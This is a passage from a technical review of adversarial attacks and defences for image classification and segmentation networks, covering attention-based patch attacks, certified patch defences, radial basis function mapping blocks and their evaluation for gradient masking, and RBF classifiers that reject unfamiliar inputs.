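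The backbones, which compute the features that the context modules combine, also differ. FCN, PSPNet and PSANet use a ResNet-50, DANet uses a ResNet-101, and DRN uses a 22-layer network. FCN and PSANet are the closest pair because they have the same type of backbone and were trained together. The difference between them at 100 pixels, 0% against 65%, is good evidence that PSANet's long-range links matter, but it comes from only one pair of networks.

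Nakka and Salzmann also built a detector that compares features inside the network with the typical features of each class. For local attacks, its area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.87 to 1.00 for recognising attacked images and 0.82 to 0.98 for finding the relabelled pixels. None of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector, a weakness in testing that Tramèr and colleagues exploited in other defences.

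### How a patch attracts attention

A perturbation can reach distant outputs through the values or through the attention weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) studied the attention weights in transformers and found that ordinary gradient attacks make little use of them.

Their explanation starts with the product rule. An attention layer multiplies its weights by its values, so its gradient has one part that goes through the weights and another that goes through the values. In the vision transformers they measured, the first part was typically only about a twentieth the size of the second, because softmax shrinks the gradient through the weights when it saturates. PGD therefore treats the weights as nearly constant, even though a larger change to the scores could redirect them completely.

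They also worked out when one key can capture nearly all the queries. In a simplified attention layer with random inputs, the attacker could change only one token and aimed to make at least 95% of the queries put at least 99% of their attention on it. The change needed was smaller when the weight matrices were larger, when there were more dimensions, and when the average input was further from zero. An average far from zero puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so moving one key towards the queries can make it the best match for all of them.

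Trained networks have several of these properties. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, training increased the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices from 0.8 to 61. This value is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector.

Lovisotto and colleagues exploited this weakness by adding a loss that directly raises the scores between the queries and the patch's key. Because the loss uses the scores before softmax, saturation doesn't shrink its gradient. It covers all layers and attention heads (the parallel sets of queries and keys within a layer) and gives the most weight to those where the attack is already working best.

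They tested this attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch was 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image, and sat in the top left corner. It could contain any colours. The table gives accuracy after 250 steps of PGD. The attention loss here targets the class token, which collects the information a transformer uses to classify the image.

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with attention loss | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention loss |
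|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | n/a | 49.0% | n/a |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 by 384 images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

The attention loss strengthened the attack on all three transformers in the table, but adding momentum helped about as much on ViT-B and much more on DeiT-B. Part of the robustness measured with ordinary PGD was therefore due to poor optimisation. A black-box attack based on random search was far weaker, leaving ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, so the failure of such an attack would be little evidence that an attention layer is safe.

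Both transformers in the table that use 224 by 224 images did much worse than the ResNet. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same basic architecture, but their accuracy under the strongest attack differed by 13 points, so training must also matter. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a convolutional network. Placing the patch in the corner therefore favours the ResNet, whose features depend mostly on nearby pixels.

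The same attack worked on DETR, an object detector that passes convolutional features through a transformer. The test used 100 photographs and a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which covered less than 0.64% of each image. The patch reduced the mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 100) of the ResNet-101 version from 54.4 to 31.8 with an ordinary loss, and to 2.1 with the attention loss added. The score ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was hiding objects elsewhere. With a ResNet-50, the attention loss reduced the score only to 21.0.

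These results suggest attacking the context encoder with an added loss on the scores θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ), to see whether the lung outlines fail. The encoder's non-local step turns these scores into softmax weights, as transformers do, but without the division by √d that transformers use to limit saturation. He and colleagues' attack used an ordinary segmentation loss, so it may have missed perturbations that work by redirecting the weights.

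### Limiting how far a patch can reach

Some defences against patches limit global context instead of adding it. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) restricts the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one feature. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field of the final features is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, so a small patch can affect most of the features.

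Xiang and colleagues note that a feature depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. This helps to explain why changes 100 pixels away had no effect on FCN, although the receptive field of its ResNet-50 backbone is in principle large enough to include them.

Xiang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image and checked which label each final feature would give on its own. On ImageNet, the share of wrong local labels rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, while the network as a whole misclassified 99.9% of the images. The patch produced a few extremely large features, which dominated the average behind the network's final decision.

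Small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can affect. If a network computes a feature at every eighth pixel, and each feature depends on a 17 by 17 pixel region, a 32 by 32 pixel patch can affect at most 6 by 6, or 36, features. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 28 by 28, or 784, features, so at least 748 are unaffected.

Ordinary averaging can still fail. If each clean feature adds 1 in favour of the correct class and each of the 36 corrupted ones adds −30, the total is 748 − 1,080 = −332, and the network gives the wrong label. PatchGuard looks for a region with abnormally strong evidence for a class and removes it before adding up the rest. An attacker who keeps the corrupted features small enough to avoid detection has little effect on the total.

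For some images, this makes it possible to prove that no single connected patch up to a known size, anywhere in the image, can change a correct label. The restriction somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. A network with 17 by 17 receptive fields can match AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet, but AlexNet is a much older and simpler network than ResNet-50.

Segmentation needs a different approach, because the network has to label the hidden pixels too. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced demasked smoothing, which hides parts of the image and fills them in with a second network. An ordinary segmentation network then labels the completed images.

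In one version, the defender divides the image into columns as wide as the largest permitted patch and makes five masked copies, with each column visible in only one copy. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If the network gives a pixel the same label in all five copies of the clean image, at least three copies will still yield that label after any permitted attack, and a majority vote will keep it. Yatsura and colleagues call this certified recovery.

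Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee. The defender chooses a set of masks so that, for any possible patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The network labels the unmasked image and each masked copy, and the defender raises an alarm at any pixel where the labels differ. Suppose all the labels for a pixel match on the clean image. An attack doesn't change the copy in which the patch is hidden, so the pixel's label in that copy stays the same. If the attack changes the pixel's label in the unmasked image, the two labels differ and the defender raises an alarm.

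On ADE20K, a varied set of scenes with 150 classes, Yatsura and colleagues certified recovery for 46% of pixels against patches covering 0.5% of the image, and detection for 63% against patches covering 1%. A certificate guarantees that a patch cannot change a pixel's label unnoticed, but the original label may be wrong. The defence is also slow. Processing 2,000 images on five graphics cards took 1.2 hours for recovery and two hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 seconds per image on one card.

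These figures are for BEiT-B, a transformer segmentation network. A defence can therefore limit a patch's influence without removing global context from the network, as long as enough of the masked copies exclude the patch.

### Newer patches for streets and transformers

Research from 2025 and 2026 weakens the case that attention alone spreads a local perturbation. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch trained against PIDNet-L, a convolutional network. The patch caused wrong labels at pixels it did not cover. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports black-box patches that make both convolutional and transformer classifiers predict a chosen class.

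In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a universal patch against both a transformer, SegFormer, and a convolutional network, PIDNet-S. They began with SegFormer because they expected its global attention to make it easier to attack. They then added PIDNet-S and encouraged the gradients from the two networks to point in similar directions. The patch covered 1.9% of a Cityscapes image and was usually placed near a pole, the class SegFormer was least certain about.

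| Network | Type | Clean mIoU | With random patch | With OmniPatch | Relative drop from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | Transformer | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.678 | 8.8% |
| PIDNet-S | Convolutional | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.730 | 16.1% |
| PIDNet-L | Convolutional | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.753 | 16.7% |
| BiSeNetV1 | Convolutional | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.641 | 10.3% |

SegFormer had the smallest drop of the six networks tested, even though the patch was trained directly against it. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Aggarwal and colleagues' premise. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had to shrink the images for SegFormer, and a patch trained for several networks may not be the strongest for any of them. They tested only digital images, so the results don't measure how well a printed patch would work on a real street.

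### Separating context from everything else

None of these attacks was tested on the context encoder or the denoising blocks. They also changed only part of each image, whereas He and colleagues' attack could change every pixel. An attacker who can change the whole image can alter the pixels around each target directly, and so needs long-range links much less. When Nakka and Salzmann allowed changes everywhere, they relabelled 82% to 92% of the pixels on FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet alike. A non-local module could therefore make a network more robust to faint changes across the whole image but more vulnerable to a patch.

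A controlled experiment could test both possibilities. Researchers would train four versions of one segmentation network with the same backbone, data and training procedure, and repeat each training run several times:

- one without a context module;
- one with a non-local module;
- one with the same module limited to a small window around each position;
- one with the non-local weights fixed at 1/N, where N is the number of positions.

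They would attack every version with small perturbations at several distances from the target, then with whole-image perturbations at several budgets. The attacks would need random starts, many steps and, where the weights can change, a loss on the attention scores.

If long-range links spread local perturbations, the full non-local version should fail at distances where the windowed version still works. If the attention weights are the main weakness, fixing them at 1/N should remove most of the extra damage. If all four versions are equally vulnerable to distant changes, the differences between published networks probably come from their backbones or training. The whole-image attacks would separately test He and colleagues' claim that the module makes segmentation more robust.

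A simpler experiment needs no new training, since the trained DANet is public, as is Nakka and Salzmann's attack code. A researcher could run an attacked street scene through DANet but replace its position-attention weights with those computed from the clean image. If the missing cars reappear, the attack depended on changing those weights. If the cars stay hidden, the perturbation acted through the values, the channel attention or the convolutions.

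## Radial basis feature mapping inside a convolutional network

Radial basis functions (RBFs) change how a network treats the features at a single position, whereas non-local layers change how much those features depend on the rest of the image. Each RBF unit responds strongly only to features near its centre. The use of RBFs as a defence comes from the linearity hypothesis, which is that adversarial perturbations work because neural networks behave too much like linear models.

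### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave this way because designers build them from nearly linear parts. ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Sigmoid units are curved, but designers tune them to work mostly in the middle of their range, where the curve is almost straight. Both choices make training easier.

Their main evidence was that FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, worked so well. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.25, it made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. They also plotted the logits for one image as the perturbation grew, and the curves consisted of straight pieces.

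*Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) describes this as the most accepted theory at the time, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes it. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the hypothesis were right, an image and its FGSM copy should lie in the same region, but in the paper's tests they lay in different ones. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. The paper also found a strong association between robustness and how linear a network was in practice.

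Curvature is therefore a poor goal in itself. A linear function with small weights is hard to attack because its output can change only a little within the perturbation budget. Qin and colleagues improved robustness with a regulariser that makes the loss more linear. An RBF unit helps only if its output changes little everywhere within the budget.

### Shallow and deep RBF networks

In a shallow RBF network, the probability of a class falls as the image moves away from a centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one on MNIST. With a maximum perturbation of 0.25, FGSM made it mislabel 55.4% of the images, compared with 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier. The RBF network was also much less confident in its wrong labels, averaging 1.2% against 79.3% for the softmax classifier. Its average confidence on clean images was 60.6%.

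They called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", meaning that they have low confidence when fooled. The network still mislabeled more than half of the images. The paper doesn't give the network's error rate on clean images, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the attack caused. Low confidence is useful mainly when a system can decline to answer, as the RBF classifiers in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) can.

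Two other tests compared the shallow networks. On 10,000 images of random noise, the softmax classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 59.8% of the images, while the RBF network never did. The second test used perturbations computed using a deep network. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. Chance agreement among nine wrong digits would be about 11%, so the RBF network still shared many of the deep network's weaknesses.

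RBF units also generalise poorly. A handwritten 3 shifted a few pixels sideways may be far from a centre that fits the original. Deep networks normally solve this by building up features over many layers, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model that resisted the perturbations had a high error rate even on its training images.

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, explains the difficulty by the shape of the Gaussian curve, which is nearly flat far from its centre. A unit whose centre starts in the wrong place receives almost no gradient to move it. Ordinary gradient descent brought his RBF-type networks to at most about 85% accuracy on MNIST. He then trained them with "pseudogradients", which replace the true derivative of the exponential with one that falls off more slowly.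 This raised clean accuracy to 97.0%, compared with 98.6% for a ReLU network. He reports accuracies above 90% under attacks that left ReLU and sigmoid networks below 2%.

### The mapping block

Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, took a less drastic approach. They kept an ordinary convolutional network and added an RBF block alongside the output of each convolutional layer. The block works on one position at a time. Let f be the vector of K features at that position, and c₁ to c_P the centres of P RBF units. The block first measures how far f is from each centre:

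D(f, cₖ) = (f − cₖ)ᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (f − cₖ)

The superscript T turns the column of differences into a row, so the result is a single number. If Ψ is the identity matrix, D is the squared Euclidean distance. Other choices of Ψ give a Mahalanobis-like distance, which weights the features differently and can take correlations between them into account. A Gaussian then turns each distance into a response between 0 and 1, and the block adds the responses up with weights wₖ and a constant b:

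φₖ = exp(−βₖ D(f, cₖ))

g = Σₖ wₖ φₖ + b

Finally, the network joins g to the original features, giving [g, f], and passes both to the next layer.

For example, with two features, Ψ could be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, whose inverse has entries 0.25 and 1. If f differs from the centre by 2 in the first feature only, D is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and with β = 1 the response is 0.37. If it differs by 2 in the second feature only, D is 4 and the response is 0.018. The response therefore falls much less when the first feature varies than when the second does. All the centres in a layer share Ψ, which sets the shape of the Gaussians, while each centre has its own βₖ, which sets the width.

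The usual Mahalanobis distance takes its matrix from the covariance of the data, which doesn't work well here because the features change throughout training. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues instead learn Ψ by backpropagation, together with the centres, the widths and the rest of the network. Older RBF networks find their centres by clustering, then fit the weights. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) still lists this extra step and the difficulty of stacking several layers as drawbacks of the RBF architecture.

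They expected that separating the classes would make the network more robust. Cover's theorem implies that points which a flat boundary can't separate often become separable after a nonlinear mapping into more dimensions. If the classes are well separated after the mapping, a small perturbation should not move an image across the boundary. Other defences add a term to the training loss to achieve the same separation.

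Some dimensions in the published equations don't match. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues state that Ψ has K rows and P columns. But f − cₖ has K entries and only a square matrix has an inverse, so the formula for D works only if Ψ is K by K. Their poster gives this size. They also set Ψ = AAᵀ for a learned matrix A, and this product is always square, so K by P may be the size of A. In that case Ψ has an inverse only if P is at least K. The formula for g has a similar problem. It gives one number per position if the weights are plain numbers, but the text describes an output with P channels, so each wₖ may be a vector in the actual network.

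### Where a Gaussian is flat

The slope of a Gaussian shows why such a unit might resist a perturbation and might also hide one. If β = 1 and d is the distance from the centre, then D = d², the output is exp(−d²), and the slope is −2d · exp(−d²).

| Distance from centre | Output | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.073 |
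| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The curve is steepest at a distance of about 0.71 from the centre, where its slope is more than a thousand times the slope at a distance of 3. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that a small perturbation therefore has less and less effect as the input moves away from the centre.

Suppose the feature is at a distance of 3 and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. The output then changes by at most about 0.0001, so the unit is robust. Now suppose earlier layers amplify the perturbation, so that the attacker can move the feature by 2.3. They can then bring it to a distance of 0.7 and raise the output from 0.0001 to 0.61. The slope at the starting point is 0.0007 in both cases, so a tiny gradient can mean either real robustness or gradient masking.

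PGD under L∞ uses only the gradient's sign, so a small slope doesn't stop it by itself. (Beyond a distance of about 10.2, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the slope to zero, which removes the sign.) But the gradient at each pixel is a sum over every path through the network. If one path passes through an ordinary feature with a slope of 1 and another through a Gaussian with a slope of 0.0007, the ordinary feature almost always determines the sign. The attack then moves in the direction set by the ordinary feature, even if moving towards the Gaussian's centre would do more damage.

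Small changes can add up inside an RBF unit, as they do in a linear one. Suppose Ψ is the identity and a vector of 256 features differs from the centre by 0.5 in each. D is then 64, so the unit needs a small β to respond at all. With β = 1/64, the output is 0.37. Moving every feature 0.1 closer to the centre lowers D to 41 and raises the output to 0.53. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' distance allows this build-up, but de Alfaro avoided it by measuring distance with the L∞ norm, so that only the input furthest from the centre, after scaling, affects the output. If u is the largest scaling factor, the slope is never more than about 0.86u, however many inputs there are. (He prints (2/e)u², which is the square of the correct value, but it doesn't depend on the number of inputs either.)

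Concatenation creates a more basic problem, because the original features f go on to the next layer unchanged and nothing in the design limits how much that layer relies on them. An attacker can ignore the Gaussians and perturb f exactly as in an undefended network. The mapping protects the network only if training makes later layers depend heavily on g, and the experiments don't measure whether it does. The direct route through f does give the rest of the network a usable gradient, which may be why these networks trained well when deep RBF networks had not.

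Gradient-based attacks can fail even when a network has this direct route and smooth layers. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) put a smooth convolutional network with a skip connection in front of a frozen classifier and trained the combination for about one epoch. The combined model resisted both Auto-PGD and FAB, two of the attacks in AutoAttack, and the paper attributes this to gradient masking.

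### Handwritten digits

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used only clean images to train all the networks that had the mapping, so adversarial training can't explain the results. They first tested the mapping in a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST. The table gives accuracy, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Settings | Original network | With mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.3% | 99.4% |
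| FGSM | ε = 0.3 | 9.7% | 85.8% |
| BIM | ε = 0.3, 5 steps | 0.7% | 78.9% |
| SPSA | ε = 0.3 | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| MIM | ε = 0.3, 10 steps | 0.5% | 64.3% |
| PGD | ε = 0.1, 40 steps | 13.7% | 81.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner (L2) | 50 steps | 18.1% | 98.8% |
| Gaussian noise (L2) | ε = 20 | 72.3% | 75.1% |

The improvement under the gradient-based attacks is large, and clean accuracy doesn't suffer. But PGD had a budget of 0.1, a third of the budget in the rows above it, so 81.6% under PGD is a weaker result than 78.9% under BIM. The attacks at 0.3 were also very short. With five steps, BIM can reach the edge of the budget only if every step is at least 0.06 and almost none goes in the wrong direction. MIM, which took ten steps and used momentum, lowered accuracy by 14.6 points more than BIM did. The experiment stops there, although accuracy was still falling.

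The Carlini and Wagner result is the strangest in the table. With no fixed budget and enough steps, the attack should fool any classifier on nearly every image, because in the worst case it can turn one digit into another, so the useful measure is how large the perturbations have to be. An accuracy of 98.8% means that the search almost never finished. Fifty steps were too few even against the original network, which still classified 18.1% of the images correctly.

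Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also list results for other MNIST defences, apparently as their designers reported them. One, a binary version of analysis by synthesis (ABS), kept 85% to 86% accuracy under FGSM, BIM and MIM, well above the mapping's 64.3% under MIM. They object that it works only on simple pictures, because it reduces each pixel to black or white. The objection is reasonable, but the provably robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested has a higher guaranteed accuracy at ε = 0.3 than the mapping achieved under any attack with that budget.

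### Tighter clusters

To test the idea behind the mapping, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured how well the features of the ten digits formed separate clusters. One measure, the silhouette coefficient, is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is an image's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For example, it is 0.25 if a is 3 and b is 4. The mapping raised the average coefficient from 0.26 to 0.43. It also raised the Calinski-Harabasz index, another measure of compactness and separation, from 1,658 to 2,570. Three measures that compare the clusters with the true labels hardly changed, because the networks with and without the mapping both labelled about 99% of the digits correctly.

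These scores support the claim that the mapping separates the classes, but they don't establish that the separation causes the robustness. They measure where the network places MNIST images, not how far a perturbation can move them. The silhouette coefficient could rise even if the mapping amplified perturbations while widening the gaps between clusters. Repeating the measurement on attacked images would be more informative.

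### Chest X-rays

The second test used the NIH ChestX-ray14 collection, which has 112,120 images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues grouped all 14 diseases into one "positive" class and trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image classifier, on 90,000 images split equally between positive and negative. They attacked 200 test images with five steps of BIM under L∞ and with an L1 version, which limits the total size of the pixel changes. The paper doesn't give the limit on the size of the pixel changes for these attacks.

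| Network | Clean | L1 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with added Gaussian noise | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| With feature squeezing | 57% | 55% | 54% |
| With radial basis mapping | 74% | 63% | 65% |

Because the test has only two classes, the rise from 0% to 65% should be judged against a program that always answers "negative". With 93 positive and 107 negative images, that program scores 53.5%, and no perturbation can change its answer. Feature squeezing, which stores each pixel value with fewer bits, scores hardly better than that, even on clean images. The mapped network beats it by 10 to 12 points. With only 200 images, a score of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so this advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

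### Skin lesions

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also added the mapping to two medical segmentation networks, U-Net and V-Net. They trained both on 2,000 photographs of skin lesions from a 2017 challenge and tested them on 150 others. They attacked both with dense adversary generation, using 10 and 30 steps and a perturbation factor of 0.03. The table gives average Dice scores.

| Network | Defence | Clean | 10 steps | 30 steps |
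|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | None | 0.774 | 0.559 | 0.440 |
| U-Net | Adversarial training | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.670 |
| U-Net | Radial basis mapping | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| V-Net | None | 0.807 | 0.532 | 0.387 |
| V-Net | Adversarial training | 0.792 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| V-Net | Radial basis mapping | 0.821 | 0.738 | 0.694 |

The mapping gave the highest score in three of the four attacked comparisons and slightly improved the clean scores. The exception was V-Net after 30 attack steps, where adversarial training did better. The adversarially trained V-Net's score hardly changed between 10 and 30 steps, while the mapped V-Net lost another 0.044, so a longer attack might have widened the gap. Xie and colleagues, who designed the attack, allowed it up to 200 steps.

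Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also express each result as a percentage drop from the undefended network's clean score. This is misleading because it counts the mapping's better clean accuracy twice, once in the clean score and again in the smaller drop. After 10 steps, the drop is 8.5% for the mapped V-Net and 11.8% for adversarial training. Measured from each network's own clean score, both drops are 10.1%.

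The adversarial training baseline may have been weak. The adversarially trained U-Net scored higher on images attacked for 10 steps than on clean ones, although the attack is meant to lower the score. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained with single-step FGSM images, but don't describe their own settings for adversarial training. They dismiss the method partly because a defender can't know the attack in advance, but Mądry and colleagues' version prepares a network for any perturbation within a set size limit. The experiments include no clearly described comparison with that version.

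### Which part of the block helps

A further experiment on V-Net held Ψ fixed as the identity matrix, held the widths β constant, or did both.

| V-Net | Clean | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 0.807 | 0.532 | 0.387 |
| Mapping, Ψ and β both fixed | 0.800 | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| Mapping, only β learned | 0.772 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| Mapping, only Ψ learned | 0.820 | 0.701 | 0.646 |
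| Mapping, both learned | 0.821 | 0.738 | 0.694 |

Learning both the distance and the widths gives the best scores, so the Mahalanobis-like distance appears to help. But the simplest version, with ordinary Euclidean distance and fixed widths, provides about three quarters of the improvement after 30 steps. Learning the widths alone lowers the scores, though by no more than about one and a half standard errors.

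The complete version mostly failed by marking too much skin as lesion. After 30 steps, the share of healthy pixels it labelled as lesion rose from 1.4% to 4.2%, while the share of lesion pixels it missed fell from 17% to 15%. A doctor using it would more often see a lesion marked too large than one left unmarked.

The experiment has no control for the extra channels. Replacing the Gaussians with an ordinary convolution would provide one, as the null block does in the denoising experiments. Passing on only g, without the original features, would show how much the concatenation matters. The number of centres might matter too, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't say how many they used.

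### Checking for masked gradients

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked for gradient masking using four of the tests suggested by Athalye and colleagues, and they report that the network passed all four.

On MNIST, single-step FGSM did less damage than iterative BIM, as expected, but the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks is less reassuring. With the mapping, accuracy was 78.9% under BIM and 70.9% at the same budget under SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs. On the original network, it was 0.7% under BIM and 32.0% under SPSA. Adding the mapping therefore made BIM much weaker relative to SPSA, as gradient masking would. But MIM, which also follows gradients, lowered accuracy further, to 64.3%, so the gradients must still have been somewhat useful. BIM's five steps may have been too few. The paper doesn't give the number of steps for SPSA, so we can't compare the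 effort behind the attacks.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cited their segmentation results as evidence that black-box attacks did not beat white-box ones. For the black-box attacks, they made perturbations on one network and tested them on another. Perturbations from the plain U-Net reduced the mapped U-Net to a Dice score of 0.734 and the mapped V-Net to 0.721. Both scores are lower than after the 10-step white-box attack (0.762 and 0.738) but higher than after the 30-step one (0.725 and 0.694). They don't report how many steps the black-box attack used. If it used 30, the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be, but if it used 10, the black-box attack was stronger on both networks.

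The transferred perturbations also provide some of the best evidence for the mapping. Images made on the plain U-Net lowered V-Net's Dice score by 0.171 without the mapping and by 0.100 with it. Flat Gaussians in V-Net can't have interfered with this attack, because it used only U-Net's gradients. However, a perturbation can transfer badly if the two networks' internal features differ enough. Images made on the mapped V-Net gave the mapped U-Net a higher score, 0.796, than clean images did.

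Larger budgets reduced accuracy more, as they should, but a stronger check would also require accuracy to fall to the level of guessing. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues plot accuracy under PGD for MNIST budgets up to 0.5, where it should be about 10%. Their evidence from gradient-free attacks comes from SPSA and random noise. Noise is a poor substitute for an attack because it doesn't search for harmful changes, and the mapping improved accuracy under noise by less than three points.

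They also plot the distribution of gradient values and conclude that the gradients are numerically stable. This is evidence against the kind of underflow that stops PGD completely. It doesn't show whether the gradients point towards the most harmful perturbations, which is the concern when a flat Gaussian is next to an ordinary feature.

### No published re-test

No adaptive evaluation of the mapping appears to have been published. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while this one appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference. AutoAttack, now the usual minimum test, did not exist until the following year. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack so that masked gradients don't distort its comparison of activation functions with different curvature. *Reducing information dependency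 does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the standard advice as using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks and checking that they have converged. The 2019 tests used diverse attacks, but these were not adaptive, and the MNIST results give no sign that they had converged.

An attacker could begin with AutoAttack on the MNIST network and then exploit two weaknesses of the design. The first attack would use de Alfaro's pseudogradients, which are a natural fit for backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker would run the real Gaussian in the forward pass but compute the gradient as if the Gaussian were wider, so that distant centres still influence each step. The second attack would treat the Gaussian responses as constants and follow only the gradient through the original features. If it succeeded, that would show that later layers still depend on those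 features enough for an attacker to bypass the mapping. The MNIST network has only three convolutional layers, so both attacks could run for thousands of steps on an ordinary graphics card.

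## Radial basis classifiers that reject unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier has to choose one of its classes, even for an image unlike anything in its training data. If RBF units form the output layer, the network can measure how far an image's features are from each class, choose the nearest class, and reject the image if even that class is too far away. This design also leaves no path that bypasses the RBF units, unlike Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' mapping block.

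### Distance to a class

LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters, already worked this way. Softmax outputs later replaced the design, largely because it was hard to train. Pourya Habib Zadeh, Reshad Hosseini and Suvrit Sra returned to it in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*. Their network turns an image x into a feature vector f(x), then computes a distance for each class k:

dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀ f(x) + bₖ‖ₚᵖ

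Here Aₖ is a learned matrix and bₖ a learned vector. With p = 2, this is a squared Mahalanobis-like distance from f(x) to a centre, and with p = 1, it is a sum of absolute values. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance, but rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold T.

For an image with correct class y, the training loss is

L = d_y + Σ max(0, λ − dₖ), summed over the wrong classes k

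The first term pulls the image towards its own class. The second pushes it away from each wrong class until its distance from that class reaches the margin λ, after which that class no longer contributes to the loss. The loss contains no Gaussians, so its gradient doesn't fade far from a centre. The distances also give an attacker a usable gradient.

For example, take two features, three classes with centres at A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (0, 6), squared Euclidean distance, and T = 4.

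| Image | Features | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image of A | (1, 1) | 2 | 26 | 26 | Accept as A |
| Unfamiliar image | (7, 7) | 98 | 50 | 50 | Reject |
| Image of A, small perturbation | (3, 1) | 10 | 10 | 34 | Reject |
| Image of A, larger perturbation | (5, 1) | 26 | 2 | 50 | Accept as B |

With λ = 30, the clean image's training loss is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The last image is as close to the wrong centre as the clean image is to the right one, so no threshold on distance can separate them. An attacker whose budget only reaches the third row fails, but one with a somewhat larger budget gets the image accepted.

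The circles in this example make the accepted regions look smaller than they can be in practice. Habib Zadeh and colleagues used ten features, and in their attack experiments Aₖ reduced these to two numbers per class. An input's features can therefore change in eight independent directions without changing its distance to that class. The accepted region extends without limit in those directions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that rejection makes each class's region finite and narrow.

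### Counting refusals

A single accuracy figure under attack is not enough to judge a classifier that can refuse images, because it could avoid every error by refusing every image. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 40. Its clean accuracy is 95% if refusals count as errors and about 99% if they are left out. Under attack, it might label 300 images correctly, get 200 wrong and refuse 500. Its accuracy is then 80% if refusing an attacked image counts as a success, but only 30% of all the images get the right label, and 60% of the labels it gives are right.

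Which figure matters depends on how the classifier is used. A refusal may be harmless if a person can take over, but an attacker who wants to stop the system from working may only need to cause refusals.

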